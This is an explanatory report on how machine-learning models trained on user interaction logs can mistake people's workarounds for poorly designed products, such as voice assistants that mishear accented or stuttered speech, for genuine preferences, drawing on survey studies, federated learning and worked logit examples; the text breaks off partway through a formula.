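# When models trained on user behaviour learn workarounds for bad design

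## What is the problem, and where was it first described?

Many companies train the machine-learning models in their products on records of what users do. Keyboard apps use such models to suggest the next word, voice assistants to interpret requests, and online shops to decide which goods to show first. Training on past behaviour can improve the results as long as that behaviour shows what people want from the product. It works less well for people whom the product serves badly, because they resort to workarounds, and the model can learn these as if they were what the users wanted.

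Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people about accents and synthetic voices for *It's not a representation of me*. One of them, who has an Indian accent, had asked a voice assistant to set a timer while alone in a quiet room, and the assistant ran a web search instead. It set the timer only after the speaker put on an American accent, and the speaker was left wondering whether typing, or just opening the app, would be faster. If this person then switched to typing, the assistant's records would show a few spoken requests, a web search that led nowhere, and a long run of typed commands that worked. A model trained on those records could wrongly learn that this person likes typing, when they had switched because speaking didn't work.

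In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States about what they do when speech recognition fails them. The most common answer, at 82.8%, was that they repeat themselves. Of the 129 people whose questionnaire included the option, 69.0% said they finish the task by hand. The researchers recruited participants through flyers, online advertisements and word of mouth, so these percentages may not hold for all speakers of those dialects.

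An *interaction log* is a record of what users did with a product, such as clicks, queries, corrections, repeats and deletions. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a developer treats as a judgement without asking the user for one, as when a click counts as approval. Recommender systems typically rely on it, but *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) points out that learning from it directly fails to capture what people really prefer, partly because people click more on items near the top of a list. *Retraining* means fitting a new version of a model to newer logs. *Exclusionary design* works for the users its makers had in mind but imposes extra effort or failure on others, whether or not anyone intended it. *Coping behaviour* is what those others do to get by, and a *workaround* is a single act of it. A *preference* is what a user would choose if every option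 worked equally well for them, which may differ from what they chose in the product as it is. *Federated learning* trains a shared model across many devices or institutions, which send in changes to the model but keep the raw data.

Typing to an assistant counts as a workaround under an older definition by Gasser, even though the makers provided the keyboard. *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani, 2025) quotes this definition, which includes both using a computer in ways its designers did not intend and avoiding it in favour of some other means. By typing, the speaker with the timer would be avoiding speech recognition.

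### The passage of 2019

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in five sentences of section 6.1, on bias in training data. The long survey collects the field's unsolved problems. Its contributors came from 25 institutions and wrote it after a two-day workshop at Google's office in Seattle. Researchers already knew about workarounds, and the survey itself cites earlier work on models that turn out unfair because of the process that generated their data. The passage connects the two by noting that the product's own design can spoil the data.

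Kairouz and colleagues ask the reader to suppose a product whose makers neglected inclusive design, and a model whose training data come from people's use of it. Their argument then comes to four claims:

1. People cope with a design that does not include them.
2. The logs record the coping in place of what the people intended.
3. A model that learns from these logs may ignore the poor experience of some groups, or perpetuate it.
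4. The harm can be difficult to detect while the training keeps people's data private.

The wording is cautious. "Might" occurs four times in the two sentences that carry most of the argument.

An experiment with software forms illustrates how a record can capture a user's workaround instead of their intent. Zaheri and colleagues had 15 participants copy prepared records into three simple applications, and many of the records did not fit. For instance, one form had room for a single phone number where the record listed three, and some participants entered the first and dropped the rest. Participants met 675 such misfits and tried a workaround for all but 22. The researchers had written the original records, so they could compare each entry with its source and score how much had been lost. The maker of a real product has only the entry, and can't tell from one phone number whether the customer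 has one phone or three. Most of the participants had a background in computer science, and the researchers had planted the misfits on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, or to whom.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since some people who type do like typing. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) describes a tool that compares records of how different people carry out tasks on a computer. It treats unusual times or numbers of actions only as possible signs of a design fault, which someone then has to inspect or test. A record alone cannot establish whether a shortcut that one person used was available or accessible to another. For the person with the timer, the typed commands are equally consistent with a dislike of speaking and a failure of speech recognition.

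"Ignore" and "perpetuate" are different harms, and Kairouz and colleagues do not explain how either happens. A model can ignore a poor experience just by predicting the next action correctly. If the user types every time, "will type" is the right prediction, and the model's high score doesn't show that speech had failed. The poor experience is perpetuated when the product acts on that prediction. It might open the keyboard first for this user, or its makers might put less work into speech for similar users. The user then has even less reason to speak, and the next log will contain still more typing.

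The claim about detection depends on how federated training runs. On phones, the engineer first makes sure the app stores the necessary data on each device. Kairouz and colleagues note that an app may have to store user interaction data to provide labels, the answers the model learns from. A workaround could enter the training through this data. A server then selects some phones, typically 50 to 5,000 per round, and may take only those that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Each phone downloads the current model, computes a change to it from its own data and sends the change back. The server combines the changes, updates the shared model and starts again, usually for 500 to 10,000 rounds.

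The raw logs stay on the phones. Many systems also add secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many phones' changes, or differential privacy, which limits and blurs each person's contribution. An engineer working from the combined result therefore cannot look up the failed timer request that came before all the typing. When the survey appeared, Google was already using federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it in its QuickType keyboard and to recognise the words "Hey Siri" on the iPhone, so typing and speech were among its first uses.

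Kairouz and colleagues also write that all machine learning from user interaction shares this risk, but that it is especially worth noting in federated learning because the data come from apps on individual devices. A company that keeps every log on its own servers can make the same mistake, though it has a better chance of finding it. They add in a parenthesis that such interactions might call for "a fundamental fix to the product interaction model". The person with the timer, for example, needs an assistant that understands an Indian accent, and a model that predicts their typing more accurately or more fairly would not provide one.

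Kairouz and colleagues make this argument in a survey, but they ran no experiment on it and measured no product in which it had happened. Where they say that interactions might not express intent, they cite only a 2018 study, with a "cf.", of how women in South Asia manage privacy on phones that they often share. That study is not about training models. The survey's summary of its fairness section mentions the bias that can come from selecting devices but leaves out coping. Kairouz and colleagues do call it a "crucial problem" to find out how far anyone can identify or mitigate biases in the process that generates data. In 2019, the idea was a plausible hypothesis that nobody had yet tested as a whole.

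### Missing data and misleading data

This problem is easily confused with under-representation, a more familiar one in which a model has too little data about a group and so serves it badly. Section 6.1 of the survey covers under-representation first and at greater length, listing seven ways in which federated training can skew whose data count. For example, if the server keeps the answers that arrive first, it will favour people with newer and faster phones.

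Later, *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) used the name "participation bias" for what can happen when the rules for selecting devices overlook differences in their resources and data. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) measures the effect in a model that predicts where a person will go next. Leaving low-tier devices out of training, a common way to avoid waiting for slow ones, reduced fairness across devices by 16.23% but hardly changed accuracy, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm. But the cause is plain once someone looks for it, and the obvious fix to try is including the slow devices again.

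When users work around bad design, the data on their behaviour are misleading, and collecting more won't help. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the difference between missing and misleading data with two invented colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it rates women lower. He also collects many more examples of women, but the results don't change, because the ratings were a stand-in for actual qualification and the new ones have the same bias.

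Suresh and Guttag call the detector's fault *representation bias* and the hiring model's fault *measurement bias*. Coping behaviour in a log is also measurement bias, because a typed command is used as a measure of preference, and for some people it is a poor one. Suppose 70 of every 100 speakers of some dialect would rather speak than type if both worked equally well, but speech recognition fails them so often that 60 of those 70 type anyway. Together with the 30 who do prefer typing, that makes 90 typists in the log. A sample of 50,000 such people would give a much more precise estimate than a sample of 50, but both would be estimating the 90% who type, not the 30% who prefer typing.

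The same group can suffer from both problems, and one can turn into the other. Another person Michel and colleagues interviewed, a speaker with an African accent, gave up on a voice assistant after repeated failures. That person's attempts could mislead a model about what they wanted, and after they quit, the model received no more data from them.

A team that mistakes one problem for the other may do harm despite good intentions. If it finds few speakers of a dialect in its logs and recruits more of them to use the product as it stands, it will collect more of their workarounds. Recordings of their ordinary speech, with correct transcripts, could improve the recogniser itself.

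The four claims need different kinds of evidence. The report starts with surveys and field studies of what people do when a product does not fit them. It then covers the statistical reasons a model would mistake a workaround for a preference, how retraining can reinforce the mistake, whether anyone has observed that reinforcement in a real product, and whether chatbots that learn from conversations run the same risk. The privacy claim comes after these because how well federated training hides the harm matters only if there is a harm to hide. That part also covers what a developer could do to find and repair the damage without collecting everyone's logs.

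## What do people do when a product does not fit them?

*Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) is about women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh who share their phones. It was the only study Kairouz and colleagues cited when they wrote that behaviour might not express intent. Women in South Asia own fewer phones and laptops than women elsewhere, and their families often expect them to share a phone and let relatives look at what they do on it. But phone software is usually designed for one person per account, so the next person to borrow the family phone may see what a woman searched for.

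The women Sambasivan and colleagues studied had five ways of keeping some privacy: locking the phone, locking particular apps, deleting things, browsing in private modes, and avoiding some technology altogether. The study didn't examine the phones' logs, but the effect of each practice on them is fairly easy to infer. Locks should distort the data least, because they keep relatives out while the app still records what the owner does. Private modes keep sessions out of a woman's browser history, so a model trained on that history would learn only the interests she didn't mind other people finding. Avoidance leaves no record, and a *naive model*, one that takes recorded behaviour at face value, would infer that she wasn't interested.

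Deletion could mislead a model more seriously. If a video app counts a removal as a sign of dislike, it will recommend fewer such videos to a woman who enjoyed one and then removed it to hide it from her family. A woman who couldn't find out how to delete one item might wipe her whole history instead. A recommender would then have to treat her as a new customer, and an analyst might wrongly count her among people who object to personalised suggestions. Sharing a phone can also add things to her record that she never did. If her brother watches cricket on it, her account shows an interest in cricket. Sambasivan and colleagues suggest making privacy controls easier to find and designing algorithms that allow for several people using one device.

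The study is qualitative, so it shows that women do these things and why, but not how common each practice is in the three countries. It also doesn't show that any model learned something false from these practices. Wanting privacy from relatives is a real preference, and a product that learned this about its users would be mistaken only if it also inferred from these practices what they like to watch or read.

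The research describes four ways people cope with a product that does not fit them. *Accommodation* means staying with the product and changing one's own behaviour to suit it. *Concealment* means hiding one's activity from people who might see it. *Exit* means giving up a product or a feature, after which the user supplies no more data about it. *Help from another person* means having someone else operate the product. Accommodation fills the log of user behaviour with misleading records, exit and most concealment leave gaps in it, and help puts one person's behaviour under another person's name.

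### Accommodation

Most of the research on accommodation concerns speech recognition. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that the services of five large companies had error rates up to twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers. Liang and Wassink surveyed dialect speakers from 2023 to 2025 and produced the broadest count of how people respond to such errors. Participants could tick as many items as applied from a list of things people do to "fix or deal with" the trouble.

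| What people do | Share who reported it | Form of coping | What a log would hold | What a naive model could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 82.8% | Accommodation | The same request several times | Unusually strong interest in it |
| Speak louder | 72.9% of 129 | Accommodation | Loud recordings, some of which work | The person always talks this way |
| Slow down | 71.3% of 129 | Accommodation | Slow recordings, some of which work | The person always talks this way |
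| Do the task by hand | 69.0% of 129 | Accommodation, or exit from speech | Taps or typing that work | The person likes typing |
| Enunciate more | 66.7% of 129 | Accommodation | Careful recordings, some of which work | The person always talks this way |
| Change the words | 59.7% of 129 | Accommodation | A second request in other words | The new words are the natural ones |
| Stop using it | 49.8% | Exit | Nothing further | The person has no use for speech |
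| Imitate the assistant | 26.5% | Accommodation | Speech that resembles the assistant's | The person has a standard accent |
| Have someone else operate it | 21.9% | Help from another person | Someone else's voice or taps | The owner's speech now works |

The percentages come from Liang and Wassink, who did not look at logs, so the entries about logs and models are inferences. Percentages given as "of 129" exclude the 86 participants in Atlanta, who answered an earlier version of the questionnaire. That version had only one option for changing how one speaks, and 58.1% of the Atlanta participants ticked it.

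These figures call for some caution. The researchers recruited 494 people and kept the 215 who had the right background and had answered nearly all the questions. They recruited the Miami Beach group from the students and staff of one university, and part of the Atlanta group at a conference of black engineers. The Tucson group, mostly Native American, had only 25 people. All the participants described their own behaviour from memory.

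Repetition is probably the easiest behaviour in the table to recognise as a workaround, since few people who ask for the same timer three times in a row want three timers. A changed voice is much harder to spot. One participant from the Gulf Coast told Liang and Wassink about putting on a "white voice" for Siri when a request had to work straight away. If the request works, the log contains a clear recording and a correct result, with no sign that anything was wrong. A company that trained its recogniser on successful requests would then get this speaker's put-on voice and very little of their ordinary one.

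*I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), the earlier diary study, followed 30 African American users of voice technology for two weeks. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke to be understood. This proportion is not an estimate for African Americans in general, because the researchers picked people who had reported errors and attributed them to their own way of speaking. The diaries are more useful for their detail about what people did. Some participants opened the timer app and set the timer themselves instead of asking Siri. One woman reread a dictated text, replaced words in it, and decided she might as well have typed it.

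People can misremember how they speak, but some researchers have measured it. In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn and Mengesha (2024) asked speakers to imagine talking to a voice assistant, to a friend or relative, and to a stranger. According to AIP Publishing, which published the study, the speakers were 19 Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology, and they made 153 recordings. They spoke more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the imagined assistant. But the size of the change did not depend on how often they reported errors, which makes it harder to treat slow speech as a sign of bad service.

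Other speakers make adjustments too. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* reports that, in an experiment, both age groups spoke in longer and higher-pitched utterances to a physical smart speaker than to a person. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) offer the general explanation that speakers put more effort into being understood when they believe the listener is less competent with language. They cite an experiment by Pearson and colleagues in which people copied a computer's choice of words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system. This may partly explain why a quarter of Liang and Wassink's participants imitate the assistant.

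*Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* found in experiments that Amazon's Alexa recognised words less accurately when people spoke fast. Someone who slows down for Alexa therefore has a better chance of being understood, and a reason to do it again. So slow speech to a device is partly a general habit and partly a response to errors, and the two can't be separated from a recording alone. If the interviews are right, groups differ in how much else they have to change and in how often their changes still fail.

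*Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) reports on interviews and design workshops in Pittsburgh with 16 people, most of whom identified with more than one culture. One woman said that when she uses a voice assistant to call family members, "we have to deliberately mispronounce" their names or the assistant won't find them. The log would show a successful call, and a model trained on it would learn the wrong pronunciation as the family's own. Another participant tried to add Indian spices to an online shopping cart through Alexa, but neither their English names nor their Hindi ones worked. The participant wondered about learning replacement words or taking "accent training". A shop that counts completed orders would see no demand for the spices. The study recruited only people who had had bad experiences with voice assistants, so, as with the diary study, these cases show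 what can happen but not how often.

A person may also keep using the product but give up on a particular question. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* describes Black older adults who used a Google Home speaker to look for health information. When they felt that it would not understand them, some changed the way they spoke, which they compared to code-switching, or moving between language varieties to suit the listener. Others dropped the question and asked something different. A log would then contain one health question followed by another on a new subject, just as it would if the first answer had been satisfactory.

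People who speak English as a second language have further difficulties. *See what I'm saying?* (Wu, Rough and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 native English speakers with 16 native Mandarin speakers as they used Google Assistant for six tasks on a smartphone and six on a smart speaker. The tasks were shown as pictures to avoid suggesting what to say. One Mandarin speaker did not know the word "volume" and asked for a change in the "voice" or "sound". Another paused to think in the middle of a request, and the assistant stopped listening: "The command I said before is wasted." The log would show half a request followed by a new start. A naive model could treat this as a change of mind, when the speaker was still looking for a word.

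The native speakers complained instead that the assistant waited too long to answer. If a company shortened the wait because most of its users were impatient, the assistant would cut off more of the others. The experiment was small. Its Mandarin speakers were students living in an English-speaking country, so people with less practice in English may well find the assistant even harder to use.

Being cut off is an even bigger problem for people who stutter. Voice assistants contain an *endpointer*, which decides when the speaker has finished, partly from the length of the silence. Developers tune it largely on people who do not stutter. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 61 people in the United States who stutter. Of these, 25 said voice assistants cut them off often or always. Most of those who had been cut off blamed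 a pause or a block (a moment when the speaker can't get the next sound out). Of the 59 who had used an assistant, 22 often or always tried to revise what they had said. With dictation, 22 of 45 did so.

Lea and colleagues recruited participants through social media, speech clinics and word of mouth, so these shares may not hold for people who stutter in general. But a speech-language pathologist assessed each participant, and the sample includes mild, moderate and severe stutters. This makes the study stronger evidence than interviews with people chosen because they had complained.

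Some phones let the user bypass the endpointer by holding down a button while speaking and releasing it at the end. All 27 participants who reported using such a device found it useful. A log would show a person who presses a button when others say "Hey Siri", and a naive model could treat this as a preference. But participants used the button because it stopped the assistant from cutting them off, and some felt less rushed. Others had trouble saying the wake word, the phrase that makes an assistant start listening. It worked only sometimes for 17 of the 61 participants, and rarely or never for 8.

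Dictation also produces misleading records. One participant dictated a text message, and every repetition and filler word appeared in it. The message made no sense, so the participant typed it instead. If the phone kept both versions, the dictated one would look like a draft that the writer had reconsidered.

### Screen readers and the traces of coping

Blind people had to work around web pages long before anyone had to work around voice assistants. Many use a *screen reader*, software that turns the contents of a page into speech or braille, but it works badly on pages designed only for people who can see them. *More than Meets the Eye* describes how advanced users accommodate such pages by developing "a portfolio of browsing strategies" for content they cannot otherwise use.

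People's workarounds leave detailed records. *WebinSitu* (Bigham, Cavender and colleagues, 2007) compared how blind and sighted people browse by routing their web traffic through a server that recorded it. According to a summary of the paper, it followed ten blind and ten sighted people for a week and recorded key presses, mouse events and clicks on particular parts of a page. Shops and search engines can collect similar data from their own pages.

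Recognising coping in such data depends on prior knowledge. Vigo and Harper (2013), in *Coping tactics employed by visually disabled users on the web*, argue that the tactics they identified are "behavioural markers", each indicating that a specific problem is present. They want designers and software to use these markers to find the problems and remove the need to cope. If they are right, a log is less ambiguous than it first looks, at least to someone who has studied the users and knows the tactics. A model that only predicts the next click lacks this knowledge and could learn the tactic as the user's way of browsing.

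The markers may also fade as users gain experience. Vigo and Harper (2014), in *A snapshot of the first encounters of visually disabled users*, followed newcomers to the web over two months and found that last-resort tactics gave way to more sophisticated ways of exploring a page. An analyst who watched only for signs of desperation would see fewer of them over time, and could conclude that the pages had improved when the users had become better at coping with them. Users still have problems to cope with, and *Micro-Behavioral Analysis of Online Shopping Patterns for Blind Users* (Prakash, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) recommends changes to shopping sites and assistive software.

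### Exit

About half of Liang and Wassink's participants (107 of 215) said they stop using voice technology when it doesn't work for them. The share ranged from 36.1% on the Gulf Coast to 80.0% in Tucson. Liang and Wassink call this "complete discontinuation", but that is probably too strong. The option read "I just stop using it" and appeared in a list of ways to deal with trouble, so someone who stopped only for the evening could have ticked it. All the participants had also reported using voice technology regularly, so few of them can have given it up for good.

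The same requirement also biases the result in the other direction, because a survey of regular users cannot count people who left years ago. Liang and Wassink cite a 2022 study by Pospisil and colleagues, in which about 76% of those who found the effort and the worries too great would never return to voice assistants. The true rate of lasting exit could therefore be lower than 49.8% among the people surveyed but still high among everyone who ever tried voice assistants.

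A pause and a permanent exit look the same in a log until the person comes back. A naive model would treat either as a lack of interest, but there is good evidence against that interpretation. Lea and colleagues found that, of the 59 people who stutter and had used an assistant, 36 used it less than they might have because it cut them off, and 34 because it didn't understand them well enough. Only six said they used it less because it wasn't useful. Liang and Wassink found similar evidence. 160 of their participants offered voice samples to help improve recognition, and these must have included at least 52 of the 107 who stop using it.

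When people stop using a product, that also changes whose data it collects. The Gulf Coast participants were the least likely to stop and blamed themselves the most. Liang and Wassink describe them as the most likely to accept the failures and carry on. Someone reading the logs could mistake their continued use for satisfaction.

Two of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants described in more detail how they or a relative gave up a voice assistant. One had missed important meetings because Google Assistant entered them wrongly in the calendar, and went back to a paper journal. The other participant's grandmother found her iPhone hard to navigate and made her calls through Siri, which kept ringing the wrong people, sometimes at night. Her family told her to say the names properly. When they visited, they found that she had been using the right commands, so they replaced the iPhone with a flip phone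 and taught her to use speed dial. Until then, her call history would have been full of people she had never meant to ring, and a phone that suggests frequent contacts might have offered her those people first. After the change, Siri received no more data from her, so its later records would not have corrected the mistake.

### Help from another person

Relying on other people is the least studied way of coping, though it is not rare. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 47 of 215 participants said they get another person to control the device for them. The share was above a third in Miami Beach and Tucson, and about a tenth in Atlanta. The questionnaire had no questions about who helps or how often.

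Help from other people can make a product look better than it is. Suppose a man's requests to a smart speaker mostly fail, and his daughter starts making them for him. The account's success rate rises, and an engineer could conclude that the recogniser has adapted to his voice, when it is now processing hers. If the product adapts to each account, it will adapt to the daughter's voice and may recognise his even less reliably when she is out. The account would also mix his requests with her own, much as a borrowed phone does in the households that Sambasivan and colleagues studied, although those phones' owners may not have wanted anyone else to use them.

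### Habits that are also preferences

Some people who type to an assistant would keep typing even if it understood every word they spoke. Lea and colleagues asked their participants to imagine speech technology that could transcribe them accurately. Of the 61 participants, 53 said they would then be at least somewhat interested in a voice assistant, and 8 said they would have little or no interest. Some of the less enthusiastic participants preferred typing, and one reason was that speaking takes physical effort for a person who stutters, whether or not the device understands. These people really do prefer typing, so a model that learned this preference would be right.

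The respondents were answering about a product that did not exist, and people often misjudge what they would use. But the gap between their stated interest and their actual use is wide. Only 31 of the 59 who had used an assistant did so at least weekly, and a model that measured their interest by how often they used one would miss much of it.

Perfect speech recognition would not remove people's other reasons for keeping quiet either. Of the same 59 people, 22 did not want others to hear them talking to an assistant. One said they would still not use it at work, only alone or with family. Some may feel this way after years of being misunderstood, and others may just be reserved.

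People who say they would rather type can also be complaining about the product. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, one native English speaker said "I'd much rather type" because the assistant was too slow to keep up. That person would need a different fix from someone the assistant keeps mishearing.

That experiment also found a preference that was partly a workaround. Of the 16 native speakers, 12 preferred the smart speaker and 4 the phone. Among the Mandarin speakers, 10 preferred the phone, 4 the speaker, and 2 had no preference. The phone's screen showed them how the assistant had transcribed their speech, so they could find the word it had got wrong. This would matter less if the recogniser made fewer mistakes. But they also found answers in English easier to read than to understand by ear, and that would remain true even if the assistant recognised every word correctly. A shop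 that advertised phones to such customers would be serving them well, but it would be wrong to conclude that they had no use for a smart speaker, because their preference is partly due to a fault in the speaker.

Asking people what they want does not always give a reliable answer either. Wenzel and Kaufman's participants had all had bad experiences, yet when they described an ideal assistant, they did not ask for one that was fully fluent or multilingual. One thought it should pick up accents "to some extent, not to 100 percent". Wenzel and Kaufman take this to mean that years of poor service had lowered these users' expectations. In Liang and Wassink's survey, however, 81% expected speech recognition to understand them at least three-quarters of the time. The two findings may be compatible, since the survey asked how often people expect to be understood, while the workshops asked them to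 imagine something better. If Wenzel and Kaufman are right, people can adapt their wishes as well as their behaviour to a bad product, and a developer who interviews users to correct the logs could still underestimate what they want.

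## Why does a model mistake a workaround for a preference?

Someone who types to a voice assistant may like typing, or may find speaking to it too much trouble. A model trained only on records of the typing can't distinguish between these reasons, and it will treat the trouble as a dislike of speaking unless its makers have allowed for it. The size of the mistake depends on how much extra time, repetition, risk or embarrassment speaking involves for that user.

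### A worked example

Economists often describe choices with a *logit model*. Each option has a value for the person and an effort cost, and the person tends to pick whichever option is worth more after subtracting the cost. The model gives probabilities because circumstances vary: even a keen talker will type in a library. With two options, voice and typing, let *v* be how much more someone values voice than typing when both work equally well, and let *c* be the extra effort cost of voice. Then:

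share of choices that are voice = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* − *c*)))

Here exp(*x*) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power *x*. When *v* and *c* are equal, the person speaks half the time, and each one-unit increase in *v* − *c* multiplies the odds of speaking by e.

Suppose everyone values voice 1 unit more than typing (*v* = 1). The assistant understands most people, so they have no added difficulty (*c* = 0) and choose voice 73% of the time. For a second group, the assistant fails so often that using voice adds 2 units of difficulty (*c* = 2). Their *v* − *c* is −1, and they choose voice 27% of the time.

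A *learner* is a program that estimates preferences from choices. Suppose it assumes that voice takes everyone the same effort as typing, and runs the formula backwards. From the first group's 73%, it correctly estimates that they prefer voice by 1 unit. From the second group's 27%, it estimates that they prefer typing by 1 unit, although they value voice as much as the first group does. The second estimate is wrong by 2 units, which is the extra effort the learner left out.

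As long as the assistant stayed the same, the learner would still predict the second group's behaviour well, so its accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

The overall average also hides the problem. If 90% of users belong to the first group and 10% to the second, and all of them use the assistant equally often, voice makes up 68% of all choices. A learner would estimate from this that users prefer voice by about 0.8 units, which is close to the true value. An engineer would see a popular feature, because its repeated failures for the second group lower its overall share by less than five percentage points. Splitting the log by group would reveal the gap but not the reason for it, and the engineer might well attribute it to taste.

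### Do people weigh effort like this?

The example assumes that people speak less when speaking takes more effort, and several experiments support this. In the one closest to the voice assistant example, *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, Suhm and Myers (2001) tested a dictation system whose users had to correct its mistakes by repeating the words or by other means, such as handwriting or a keyboard. Repeating words does not make a recogniser more likely to get them right, though it often helps a human listener. The users preferred speech at first, then learned to avoid whichever methods did not work for them. A log that began after they had learned this would show that they avoided speech, but not that they had once preferred it.

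*Modality selection and perceived mental effort in a mobile application* (Schaffer, Jöckel and colleagues, 2011) studied people using a smartphone app with a touch screen and simulated speech recognition. People used speech more when it was the more efficient way to do a task, and recognition errors raised the threshold at which they changed how they chose. An earlier experiment with speech and an on-screen keyboard, *The influence of expertise and efficiency on modality selection strategies and perceived mental effort* (Wechsung, Schaffer and colleagues, 2010), found this threshold at three steps for experts and four for novices, so the same saving in effort doesn't affect everyone's choices equally.

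A formula like the one above can describe such choices, at least on average. *Modeling input modality choice in mobile graphical and speech interfaces* (Schaffer, Schleicher and Möller, 2015) used three experiments to build a model that predicts how often people will speak, based on how efficient speech is and how well it works. The model fitted average use well but was much less accurate for individuals, so the invented example should also be read as a description of groups.

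Effort also changes what people do in products they use every day. *A systematic review of cost, effort and load research in information search and retrieval* (McGregor et al., 2023) describes a study in which delaying Google's results by 400 milliseconds reduced the number of searches by 0.59% over six weeks. The effect was small, but so was the delay, and the drop is unlikely to mean that these people had become less curious.

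*Speech versus touch* (2005) provides evidence on the other side. It compared speech with a telephone keypad for navigating a system, and users still preferred speech even after fairly high recognition errors. The study recommends considering speech interfaces from perspectives other than efficiency. The logit model can fit this result by giving those users a high *v*. But it could fit almost any result by adjusting *v*, so a good fit does not show that the estimate of *v* is right.

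### Why more data from the same product do not help

A log from a single version of a product contains information about *v* − *c* but not about either part alone. Many combinations give the same log:

| Value of voice over typing (*v*) | Extra cost of voice (*c*) | Voice share today | Voice share if the extra cost disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 27% | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 27% | 50% |
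| −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |

Statisticians call this an *identification problem* because several explanations would produce the same data. A longer log would make the estimate of *v* − *c* more precise, but it wouldn't show which row of the table is right. A learner that assumes *c* is the same for every option always picks the last row.

Changing the effort an option requires can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose people in the second group have to repeat each spoken request twice on average, and a better recogniser reduces this to once. If they now choose voice 50% of the time, removing one repetition has raised *v* − *c* from −1 to 0. Removing the other should raise it to 1 and the voice share to 73%. If they had disliked speaking and didn't mind the repetitions, the share would have stayed at 27%.

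This calculation assumes that each repetition is equally inconvenient and that nothing else changed at the same time. A developer could help ensure the second by giving the new recogniser to randomly chosen users. The calculation also assumes that people notice the improvement. Someone who gave up on speech a year ago may not try again, and would then look like someone who never liked it.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example about pensions. Suppose people save more when deductions come out of their future pay rises than when deductions come out of their present income. An algorithm that learned from the first arrangement would infer that people prefer to save more, and one that learned from the second would infer that they prefer to save little. Each inference looks reasonable until someone compares the two. The paper points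 out that algorithms often cannot detect such influences without a control group.

The model's own measure of success may not reveal the mistake. In *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022) used mathematical analysis and simulations to study a film recommender that learns from its users' responses. They found that when users choose by a property the system doesn't represent, the recommender can do no better than random choice while appearing successful by its own measure. In a voice assistant's log, the missing property could be the effort each option takes.

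That result shows what can happen under particular assumptions, and the voice example is less extreme because the learner there predicts behaviour well. Zobel and colleagues accept that developers can deal with any specific gap once they know about it. But they argue that the system may have no automatic way to discover the gap, so somebody has to know, or suspect, that speaking is more of a burden for some users than for others.

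### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes a more general form of this mistake. It distinguishes predicting what people will do from inferring the mental state behind it, such as a preference or a judgement. When developers want to know the mental state but can observe only the behaviour, they have to infer one from the other. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an *inversion problem*.

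Inferring preferences from behaviour is like measuring distance with sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If the figure for the speed is wrong, recording more echoes won't correct the distance. Behavioural data need a similar conversion, but people tend to overlook it because a click seems to have an obvious meaning.

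Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example from medicine. Developers who want a program to read X-rays usually train it on radiologists' past diagnoses. But radiologists make more errors when they are tired, and the program will learn those errors along with the expertise. They knew of no such program that accounted for fatigue, and as far as they knew, developers did not usually collect the data on working hours needed to do so. A voice assistant's log has the same kind of gap if it records completed requests but not failed attempts.

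Some attempts to fill such gaps have worked. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure people's tendency to click on results near the top of a search page, and search engines could then allow for it in their rankings. This took only a reasonable estimate of one influence on clicks, not a complete theory of what searchers want.

Another of their suggestions works less well for workarounds. They define a preference as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they recommend comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with more considered ones, such as reading an article to the end or commenting on it. This makes sense for someone who can't resist crisps or outrage. But a person who types because the assistant keeps mishearing them has usually thought about it already, and would probably make the same choice after more thought. A learner that gave more weight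 to deliberate behaviour could become even more confident that this person likes typing. To find the preference behind the workaround, it would have to estimate what the person would choose if speech worked.

An earlier paper, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), presents a mathematical model of the mistake. The platform in the model wants only to benefit its users, so greed does not explain the mistake. It shows them a series of items, such as videos, but can observe only how long they stay.

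Each user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability *q*. Until it has had enough, it gets a value *V* from each item on average, and every item takes up time that was worth *W* elsewhere. With probability *p*, an item also hooks the impulsive side, which then goes on to the next one whether or not the thoughtful side wants to. For a user who visits the platform at all, the averages are:

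items per visit = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*V* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

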